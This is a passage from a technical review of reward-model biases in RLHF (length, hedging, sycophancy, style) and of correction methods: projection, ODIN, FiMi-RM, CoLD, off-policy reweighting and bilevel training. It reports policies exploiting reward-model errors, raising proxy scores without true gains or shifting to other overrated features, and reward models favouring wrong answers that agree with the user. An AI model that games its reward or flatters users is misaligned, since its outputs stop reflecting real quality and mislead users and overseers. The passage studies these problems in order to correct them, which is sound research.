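The fall from 2.5 to 0.5 means little by itself, because only differences between scores matter. Suppose a concise version of the same answer has the activation $(1.4, 0.2)$, which is one unit less far along the bias direction and otherwise identical. Its original score is 1.5, so verbosity added one point to the longer version's score. After projection, the concise version also lands on $(0.8, -0.6)$, so both versions score 0.5.

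When the reward head is linear, as here, with weights $\mathbf{w}$, the corrected score is

$$r' = r - (\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{p})(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})$$

This has the same form as subtracting a multiple of length, except that the network's own activation measures the feature. Like a length correction, it can remove real quality along with the bias. Matching the content of the two sets is meant to prevent this, so how well the correction works depends heavily on how well the sets match.

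### Longer solutions to the same maths problems

Fein and colleagues tested length bias on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They had a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each problem 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. These averaged 171 and 184 words, respectively. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing its answer. They used the difference between the expanded and original correct solutions as the length direction.

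The test counted how often a reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. Verbosity should not affect this count. The researchers compared an older reward model, which they call DeBERTa after its underlying network, with four newer ones, three from the Skywork family and one from AllenAI.

| Correct solution wins | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
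|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not tell right from wrong when the solutions had similar lengths, and its 83.7% on verbose solutions came almost entirely from a preference for length. The correction removed this preference and left a reward model that did slightly worse than guessing. The newer models showed the opposite bias. They lost 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution became longer, which means they often scored a short wrong solution above a long right one. The correction recovered most of this loss for three of them, but Skywork-Llama-8B improved by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

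The researchers then applied the same directions, built only from maths solutions, to RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark on which a reward model must score the best answer above its rivals. DeBERTa's rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The four newer models had penalised verbose maths solutions, but on RewardBench 2 they tended to give longer answers higher scores even before the correction. Their correlations were 0.27 to 0.47, and the correction raised them slightly. These findings are compatible, because the longer answers in RewardBench 2 may be better, or may belong to prompts that receive higher scores in general. A developer who looked only at the overall correlation would have lowered the scores of long answers and made the bias against verbose maths solutions worse.

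### What the correction costs

Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. Fein and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not suffer, and support this with a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a loss is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand. Their margin was 5 percentage points, about the spread among the top five reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard, so a correction could take the best model down to fifth place and still pass. Skywork-Llama-8B scored 89.4%, so a loss of 5 points would have increased its error rate by nearly half, from 10.6% to 15.6%. The measured losses are more reassuring than the test. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points and DeBERTa 2.2, while no Skywork model lost more than 0.8.

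Corrections can also change the scale of the scores. For one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction cut the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2, with almost no effect on accuracy. An unchanged KL penalty would then count about four times as much relative to the reward, so a policy trained on these scores would probably stay much closer to its starting point. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the scale before and after any correction.

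In a more practical test, best-of-64 selection, the small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked one. The length-adjusted win rates in the table compare the corrected reward model's picks with the uncorrected one's on 512 AlpacaEval prompts, so 50% means no improvement. The correlations are between score and length among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt.

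| Best-of-64 | Correlation, before | Correlation, after | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K accuracy, before | GSM8K accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 54.4% | 32.8% | 36.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | 51.8% | 65.8% | 65.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | 46.2% | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.5% |

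Mean accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and the average of the four newer models did not change. On AlpacaEval, the Skywork models improved by a point or two, while AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse even though its correlation moved closer to zero. The way the researchers built the AlpacaEval directions may have contributed to this. They contrasted the two longest answers to each prompt with the two shortest, which does not hold content fixed as the maths rewrites did, so the direction may have included some real quality.

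Post-hoc reward calibration, which fits one length curve across all prompts, did worse on average in both tests (49.7% on AlpacaEval and 61.2% on GSM8K). Fein and colleagues attribute this to pooling prompts, since best-of-64 only compares answers to the same prompt. Neither test involved training a policy against the corrected scores.

### Hedging, stated confidence and position

The effect on hedging was larger. Before correction, the five reward models were on average 22.6 points less accurate when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty. Correction reduced this average penalty to about zero, but it also removed some preferences worth keeping. By the researchers' standard, a reward model should rank a plain correct answer above a hedged correct one, and a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the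 hedged version of a wrong answer 0.7% of the time before correction and 60.2% afterwards. But where it had identified the right answer, it favoured the plain version 100% of the time before correction and only 59.9% afterwards.

In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward model favoured high confidence when the answer was right. The best correction strength, $\alpha$, differed between models. Full removal ($\alpha = 1$) raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. AllenAI-Llama-8B did best with half removal, which raised its correlation from 0.27 to 0.33, whereas full removal reduced it to 0.10. Choosing $\alpha$ therefore requires answers already marked right or wrong.

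Correcting position bias also had uneven results. The researchers moved the correct option among positions A to D on the same maths questions and measured how much each model's accuracy varied. After correction, the standard deviation across positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 for DeBERTa, but went from 7.6 to 7.7 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

### Why sycophancy resists

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. To measure it, Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, added a sentence in which the user suggested an answer, and recorded how often the reward model scored the suggested answer highest.

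| Agreement with the user | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Ideally the rates would be 0% and 100%. Even the best of these reward models favoured a wrong answer on about a quarter of the questions it could otherwise get right.

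The researchers built a direction from answers that agreed with the user and answers that disagreed, and projected it out. On questions from BIG-bench, a broad collection of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But its agreement with right suggestions, on questions it had got wrong by itself, also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse on both measures on the maths questions. Its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its agreement with right suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

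This direction represents agreement, whether or not the user is right. Removing only the harmful kind would require a direction that separates agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones. Fein and colleagues looked for one by training a linear classifier on the final activations. They measured its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77 for separating the two kinds of agreement, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for separating verbose from concise answers. Agreement is also useful evidence that an answer is right when the user knows the answer and the reward model doesn't.

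### Preference for particular models' styles

A reward model may also favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. To measure this, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under ten language models. If $s_m(y \mid x)$ is the log-probability per byte that model $m$ assigns to an answer, its relative familiarity is

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{k \neq m}\, s_k(y \mid x)$$

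Subtracting the median removes the part of the probability that reflects how ordinary the text is. The researchers then correlated $\Delta s_m$ with the reward model's scores.

The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The Skywork models gave lower scores to text typical of the older Llama 2 models, while DeBERTa gave that text higher scores. If this is a real bias, a policy that starts from a favoured model gets extra reward for its style. But the analysis doesn't hold quality fixed, so the correlations may partly arise because some styles are more common in good answers.

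Fein and colleagues argue that removing a single direction cannot eliminate style preference because the preference is entangled with content and varies from prompt to prompt. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on sycophancy. A linear classifier separated styles moderately well (AUC of 0.66 to 0.85), and removing one direction lowered the AUC to between 0.53 and 0.62, about as low as for length. Their division of biases into low and high complexity is best read as a record of which corrections worked, since it doesn't predict which ones will.

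### Removing length preference during reward-model training

Some methods remove the preference for length while fitting the reward model to its data. They retrain the reward model, so they are not post-hoc corrections, and they learn from a fixed dataset without accounting for changes in the policy, so they are not joint training either.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two heads, one for quality and one for length, which read the same activation. The Bradley-Terry loss uses the sum of their scores, $r^Q + r^L$, so together they must explain the annotators' choices. An additional loss pushes length information into one head and out of the other:

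$$L_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r^Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r^L, \ell)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of training examples and $\ell$ is answer length. Another term makes the two heads' weights perpendicular. Before policy training, the developer discards the length head and keeps $r^Q$. On a set of human-labelled conversations, this lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.451 to −0.03, while accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%.

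Even with a correlation near zero, the reward model picked the right answer 82.4% of the time when that answer was the longer one, but only 45.4% when it was the shorter one. One likely reason is that the loss measures correlation across answers to different prompts, while accuracy depends on the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, correct for length bias using a fitted curve instead of length itself. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model, then trains a small network to predict that model's scores from the answer's length alone. The two then train alternately, eight steps at a time. The small network refits the curve, and the reward model learns to predict the annotators' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. The fitted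 score rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes declined, so a penalty proportional to length would have been too severe for long answers.

The table compares pairwise accuracy on a test set where the better answer was longer in 58% of pairs. Zhao and colleagues trained each kind of reward model from two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B.

| Pairwise accuracy | All pairs | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter |
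|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen, ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Qwen, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma, standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma, ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemma, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The methods have nearly the same overall accuracy, although FiMi-RM closes most of the gap between the two kinds of pair. It is less clear whether the gap should close completely. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reason to prefer detailed answers, and that some prompts explicitly ask for them.

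Policies also improved. Zhao and colleagues relabelled existing answer pairs with each reward model and trained policies on them with DPO. Compared with the standard reward model, FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2% for Qwen and from 57.4% to 59.5% for Gemma, with answers about 30% shorter. Chen and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the policy wrote new answers throughout reinforcement learning. Policies trained with ODIN generally beat those trained with a standard reward model when the researchers compared answers of similar length. GPT-4 was the main judge, and the results of a small study with eight college students matched its judgments. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the policies differed by about a point or less.

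Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, apply a similar idea to process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole. They found that rewriting a step more wordily, without changing its logic, raised its score. Their correction adds a second network, the bias estimator, whose output $b$ learns to follow step length. The corrected score can be written as

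$$r^* = (r - c)\,\sigma(b) - \alpha\,\ell$$

where $r$ is the original step score and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants the developer sets. CoLD's authors call the full method "joint training", but the phrase refers to training the reward model together with the bias estimator, and the policy plays no part in it. A variant leaves the reward model frozen and trains only the estimator, which makes it much closer to a post-hoc correction.

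Zheng and colleagues used the reward models to choose among 16 solutions to each problem on two mathematics benchmarks. With solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, average accuracy was 57.9% with the original reward model, 60.1% with the frozen variant and 61.5% with the full method. The chosen solutions were 29% shorter with the frozen variant and 41% shorter with the full method. With solutions from two smaller models, retraining the reward model improved accuracy over the frozen variant by only 0.1 and 0.4 points. Most of the gain therefore didn't require changing the reward model, though the estimator still had to be trained on steps marked right or wrong.

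### Overcorrection

The newer reward models probably penalise verbose maths solutions because of earlier attempts to fix length bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for longer answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias. They did not compare the same reward model with and without the curation, so the cause remains an inference. The bias also varies with the material. The three Skywork models penalised verbosity in rewritten maths solutions but scored longer answers slightly higher on AlpacaEval. A single length penalty would therefore reduce the bias on AlpacaEval but worsen it on the maths solutions.

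Lamparth and colleagues define overcorrection as a correction that lowers the true quality of a trained policy's answers without changing any other unwanted feature. This can happen because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker one helps. It can also happen because the feature carries real information about quality, and then weakening the correction does not generally solve the problem. They distinguish overcorrection from bias substitution, in which the policy shifts to another feature that the reward model overrates and its answers get no better.

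Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that already penalised verbose maths. They subtracted a penalty proportional to length and ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths, including zero. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. However, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, training left both at their starting levels. They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which adds words and tends to lower reward model scores anyway. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test did not change, so that test would not have revealed the damage.

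Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a benchmark of fixed answers can always distinguish a successful correction from overcorrection or substitution, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, the reward model, the correction and the benchmark stay the same and only the policy's starting point differs, yet the correction improves one policy and harms another. They recommend testing a correction with at least two starting policies and measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers.

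## Why might the right reward model depend on the current policy?

The theoretical case for joint training is that the best available reward model can change as the policy changes. A reward model fitted to one collection of answers can fail on another, just as a length correction can. If it can't be accurate on every possible answer, it should at least be accurate on the answers the policy writes now, and those change during training.

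### A straight line through a curved reward

Suppose answers have length 1, 2 or 3, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0 respectively, and the reward model's score can only be a straight-line function of length. Least squares chooses the line that minimizes the average squared gap between score and true reward, so the line's slope depends on how often each length occurs.

The starting policy writes the three lengths with frequencies 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With $\ell$ for length and $r$ for true reward, the slope is

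$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell r]-\mathbb{E}[\ell]\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]-\mathbb{E}[\ell]^2}=\frac{0.8-1.6\times 0.4}{3.0-1.6^2}=\frac{0.16}{0.44}=+0.36$$

Long answers are rare here, so the line mainly reflects that medium answers beat short ones. When the policy is trained against this line with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.23$, the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies an answer's probability by 5 for each extra unit of length. This changes the frequencies of short, medium and long answers to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The average score rises from 0.40 to 0.69, while the average true reward stays at 0.40. With a weaker penalty, nearly all answers would have length 3, with a score of 0.91 and a true reward of 0.

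The same calculation gives a slope of −0.36 on the later policy's answers. The old line's average squared error on these answers is 0.50, and the new line's is 0.18.

| Length | True reward | Starting frequency | Later frequency | Importance weight | Score, old line | Score, new line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.18 |

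Labelling fresh answers from the later policy would produce the new line, but so would reweighting the old labels. An answer's importance weight is its frequency under the later policy divided by its frequency under the starting policy. With a weight of 5 on each old answer of length 3 and 1/5 on each of length 1, the old data have the later policy's proportions, and least squares returns −0.36.

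None of this would be necessary if the reward model could give each length its own score. It would then fit 0, 1 and 0 exactly under either set of frequencies, leaving no error for reweighting to reduce. Drift therefore does harm only when the reward model is too simple to fit the true reward or when data are scarce. Even here, a sample of 20 answers from the starting policy has a 12% chance of containing none of length 3. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models fail more slowly, which fits this account but doesn't prove it.

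Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier. The answers of length 3 are a tenth of the data but now carry half the total weight, so a few wrong labels among them can noticeably change the line's slope. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 100 weighted answers carry about as much information as 34 unweighted ones.

### Reweighting old comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies this idea to the Bradley-Terry loss. Let $L_\pi(\phi)$ be the average loss on comparisons between answers from policy $\pi$. Let $\phi^\circ$ be the parameters that minimise it for the starting policy $\pi_1$, and $\phi^*$ those that minimise it for the current policy $\pi_i$. By definition,

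$$L_{\pi_i}(\phi^\circ) \ge L_{\pi_i}(\phi^*)$$

This gap makes the usual estimate inconsistent, because more comparisons from $\pi_1$ only bring it closer to $\phi^\circ$. The two sides are equal if one set of parameters is best for both policies, as with the flexible reward model above. The researchers assume that human preferences are generally too complex for the reward model to represent exactly.

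Their remedy multiplies each stored comparison's loss by

$$\omega = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

The probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ belongs in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and nobody has to estimate it.

The weight of a comparison varies more than the weight of one answer because it is the product of two answers' weights. In the three-length example, a comparison between two answers of length 3 gets a weight of 25, and one between two answers of length 1 gets 0.04. For language models, each answer's weight is also a product over its tokens. If the current policy makes each token of two 50-token answers 5% more probable, their comparison gets a weight of about 130.

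The error bound in the paper reflects this problem. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the parameters fitted to $N$ weighted comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_{\pi_i}(\tilde\phi) - L_{\pi_i}(\phi^*) \le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $W$ is the largest possible weight, $C$ is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the reward model could fit random labels. Both terms shrink as $N$ grows, so the estimate is consistent. Both are also proportional to $W$. With $W = 25$, it takes 625 times as many comparisons to make the second term as small as with $W = 1$. The bound covers only the reward model and doesn't guarantee an optimal policy.

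In principle, the reward model should change after every policy update. That would cost too much, so the researchers train in stages:

1. Fit the reward model to the original comparisons.
2. Train the policy on 100,000 sampled answers.
3. Calculate the current policy's probability for every stored answer, and refit the reward model with the new weights.
4. Continue training the policy, with the KL penalty now measured from the policy at the start of the stage.

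The critic was reset after each refit of the reward model. Refitting more often did worse, although in theory it should do better. One likely reason is that each new critic stays inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples. Two refits lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes.

### Results on summaries and chatbot answers

The language-model experiments used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters, which labelled about 278,000 pairs of answers and later judged the trained policies. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. The policies came from the open model families Pythia and Qwen2.5. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer.

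| Win rate over reference answers | Before training | DPO | Standard RL | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
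| Chatbot, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Two refits beat standard reinforcement learning in every row, by 9 to 28 points on summaries and by about 3 on chatbot answers. The first row averages three runs, while the others are single runs. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, replaced the gold model as the source of labels and verdicts, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% with standard training to 62.9% and 70.4%. Further refits brought smaller gains, and the win rate levelled off at about 75% in a single run with four refits.

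The evidence that the importance weights caused the improvement is much weaker. In one comparison with Pythia 1B, standard training reached 59.6%, while keeping the original reward model but moving the reference point of the KL penalty reached 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. Most of the gain from the first refit therefore came from letting the policy move further, though each condition was run only once.

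The weights in these experiments were also almost equal. To limit noise, the researchers replaced $\omega$ with

$$\tilde\omega = \left(\frac{\omega}{0.9 + 0.1\,\omega}\right)^{0.001}$$

The fraction is capped at 10, so the weight is at most $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A comparison whose answers have become a million times less probable keeps 98.6% of its original weight, and one whose answers have become $10^{40}$ times less probable, which is possible for long answers, keeps 91%. Raising the exponent to as much as 0.03, without the cap, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, compared with 64.4% for standard training, but win rates did not rise steadily with the exponent. The reported comparisons don't include a reward model refitted with equal weights. Such a refit might help by itself, because a newly trained reward model makes somewhat different errors from the one the policy has learned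 to exploit.

The researchers did use full weights in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model of four hidden units. As the policy moved, the original reward model became inaccurate, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Refitting the reward model brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages. These results support the theory when the reward model is plainly too simple, but the language-model results mostly support the surrounding training procedure.

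The weights require the original policy's probabilities, which a developer can calculate if they generated the stored answers themselves. But public preference datasets often mix answers from several models, some of which are unavailable, and answers written by people have no such probabilities.

### When refitting settles, and where

Reweighting treats the current policy as given, but the policy is itself a response to the reward model. After a refit, it moves again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed such loops in *Performative Prediction*, a paper about predictions that alter what they predict, as when a traffic forecast changes the routes that drivers take. They call a model performatively stable if refitting it on the data it gave rise to leaves it unchanged. In the notation used here, with $\pi_\phi$ for the policy that results from reward model $\phi$, a stable point and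 an optimal point are

$$\phi_S = \arg\min_{\phi} L_{\pi_{\phi_S}}(\phi), \qquad \phi_O = \arg\min_{\phi} L_{\pi_\phi}(\phi)$$

The data stay fixed as $\phi$ varies on the left, but change with $\phi$ on the right. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl) and the data respond only weakly to the model. The theorem doesn't cover neural reward models, whose losses aren't convex, but its conditions point to ways that refitting can fail to converge.

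The three-length example shows why it matters how strongly the policy responds to the reward model. Suppose the policy trains afresh from its starting frequencies after each refit. With $\beta = 0.23$, the first line leads to mostly long answers, and the refitted line then leads to 86% short ones, with an average true reward of 0.14. The next refit overshoots to 90% long answers, with an average true reward of 0.10. With $\beta = 1$, the policy responds less, and the slopes of the successive lines are 0.36, 0.21, 0.28 and 0.24, eventually settling at 0.25.

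Even when refitting settles, the result may be poor. Suppose the true rewards are instead 2 for short answers, 0 for medium ones and 3 for long ones. With the original starting frequencies and $\beta = 0.5$, the first line slopes downwards (−0.41) because long answers are still rare. The policy's answers become shorter, and later refits steepen the slope to −1.12, −1.75 and finally −1.95. At that point 98% of answers are short, the average true reward is 1.97, and another refit changes nothing. There is a second stable point with a slope of +2.97 and an average true reward of 2.97, which is still better after subtracting the KL penalty. Refitting never reaches it from this start, because each step makes long answers rarer in the data. A reward model can therefore be accurate on nearly everything the policy writes and still prevent it from learning to write better answers.

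### Judging a reward model by the policy it produces

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) proposes accounting for the policy's response when choosing the reward model. In general, it searches for the reward parameters $\phi$ whose best policy $\pi^*_\phi$ scores highest on some outer objective. For RLHF, that objective is how well the reward model predicts people's choices between answers from $\pi^*_\phi$, whereas the bilevel form of DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons. In the terms of Perdomo and colleagues, PARL searches for the optimal point, not just a stable one.

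Let $U_\phi$ be the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to an annotator's choice between $y_1$ and $y_2$. The gradient of its average, which gives the direction in which to change $\phi$, has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi U_\phi\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[U_\phi\,\nabla_\phi\big(\log \pi^*_\phi(y_1\mid x)+\log\pi^*_\phi(y_2\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first part trains the reward model as usual on the policy's current answers. The second part measures how changing the reward model would change the answers the policy writes, and it gives more weight to changes that lead to comparisons the reward model predicts well. Repeatedly refitting the reward model omits this second part.

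That extra part improves prediction but may not improve the answers. In the first example, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, squared error and $\beta = 1$, a line with a slope of 20 that reaches zero at length 3 makes the policy write almost every answer at length 3. The line's score there is exactly right, so its average error is close to zero, compared with 0.21 at the stable slope of 0.25. But the average true reward is also close to zero. In RLHF, joint training could similarly favor a reward model whose policy writes answers that are easy to compare, whether or not they are good. PARL allows an additional penalty on the reward parameters, which could exclude extreme cases like this one.

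The second part is also expensive to compute. It requires the derivative of the best policy's parameters $\theta^*$ with respect to $\phi$, and there is usually no formula for $\theta^*$. Chakraborty and colleagues start from the fact that the training objective $V(\phi,\theta)$ is flat at its maximum, so $\nabla_\theta V(\phi,\theta^*)=0$. Differentiating this equation gives

$$\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\phi} = -\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V\big]^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}V$$

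The matrix in brackets, the Hessian, describes how sharply the objective curves around the best policy. If the objective curves sharply, a change in the reward moves the policy only a little. For a policy with a billion parameters, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert.

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient of the outer objective falls in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ updates. PARL therefore approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the reward model bring no improvement, but a much better reward model may exist elsewhere. The proof assumes exact first and second derivatives and a unique best policy. The experiments used no language models, only simulated robots that walked, opened doors and pressed buttons, with preferences computed from a known reward. PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier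 methods.

### Avoiding second derivatives

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, allow the policy to fall short of the best one, at a price. If $f(\phi,\theta)$ is the reward model's loss on the policy's answers, they minimise

$$f(\phi,\theta)+\lambda\Big[\max_{\theta'}V(\phi,\theta')-V(\phi,\theta)\Big]$$

over the reward model and the policy together. The bracket is the policy's shortfall under the current reward model. Its gradient with respect to $\phi$ is a difference between two averages of $\nabla_\phi r_\phi$, one over the best policy's answers and the other over the current policy's. Both are ordinary first derivatives, so the Hessian disappears.

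To guarantee a shortfall of at most $\delta$, the penalty weight $\lambda$ must grow in proportion to $1/\delta$, and the number of updates in the convergence theorem grows roughly in proportion to $\lambda$. Each update also needs a nearly optimal policy for the latest reward model, which requires a long run of policy training. Shen and colleagues tested the method on three Atari games, with preferences computed from the game score. On BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man, it did better than a standard method that trains the reward model and policy alternately. On Seaquest, it ended at a similar level, with steadier training.

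They also show that the bilevel problem is closely related to DPO. With one-step answers, a KL penalty and a policy free to take any form, the best policy has an exact formula. Substituting it turns the bilevel problem into the DPO loss, except that the comparisons come from the current policy rather than a stored dataset. So DPO already accounts for how the policy responds to the reward, but not for how the policy's answers drift away from the data.

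The algorithm of Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, removes the inner run as well. It trains two policies side by side. The first maximises the current reward, and the second maximises the same reward plus a small bonus, of weight $w$, for doing well on the outer objective. The reward update includes the term

$$\frac{1}{w}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{second}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{first}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]\Big)$$

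which raises the scores of the second policy's answers and lowers those of the first's. Comparing two nearby policies in this way approximates the missing derivative, with an error proportional to $w$. The algorithm updates everything in one loop, with the reward model changing more slowly than the policies, and gradually reduces $w$.

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues proved that the algorithm reaches a stationary point of the original problem, but the guaranteed rate is slow. The bound on the squared gradient falls as $k^{-1/10}$ after $k$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, so reducing the bound tenfold takes $10^{10}$ times as many steps. If the policy's objective includes a fixed bonus for randomness, the rate improves to $k^{-1/3}$, and the same reduction takes 1,000 times as many steps. The theorems apply to problems with finitely many states and actions, where the policy has a separate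 parameter for each state-action pair.

In their language experiment, the researchers trained small four-layer transformers to write cheerful tweets, using a rule-based sentiment scorer in place of human judges. Their algorithm produced more positive tweets than standard RLHF and than a method that alternated reward and policy updates without the gradient through the policy. The second result is more informative because both methods used fresh preference comparisons throughout. But the researchers set the randomness bonus to zero and replaced the table of parameters with neural networks, so the theorems don't cover the experiment. A sentiment scorer is also consistent and easy to imitate, unlike human judgement of long answers.

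### Learning the reward from demonstrations

The outer objective doesn't have to come from comparisons. If experts have written good answers, a developer can look for the reward model whose best policy makes those answers most probable. The tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues sets out this approach, known as inverse reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty, the exact solution for the policy gives the gradient directly:

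$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi^*_\phi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

An update to the reward model raises the score of the expert's answer and lowers the scores of the policy's own answers. This update accounts for how the policy changes in response to the reward, without requiring a Hessian.

In the original three-length example, suppose every expert answer has length 2. For a straight-line reward, the gradient for the slope is proportional to 2 minus the policy's average length. The slope rises until the average reaches 2, where the frequencies of short, medium and long answers are 0.26, 0.47 and 0.26. No other straight-line reward produces more medium answers from this starting point. But a straight-line reward can only match the experts' average length, so over half the answers are still too short or too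 long.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which the tutorial also describes, merges the reward model into the policy. In each round, the policy from the previous round, $\pi_t$, writes an answer $y'$ to a prompt for which there is an expert answer $y$. Training then minimises

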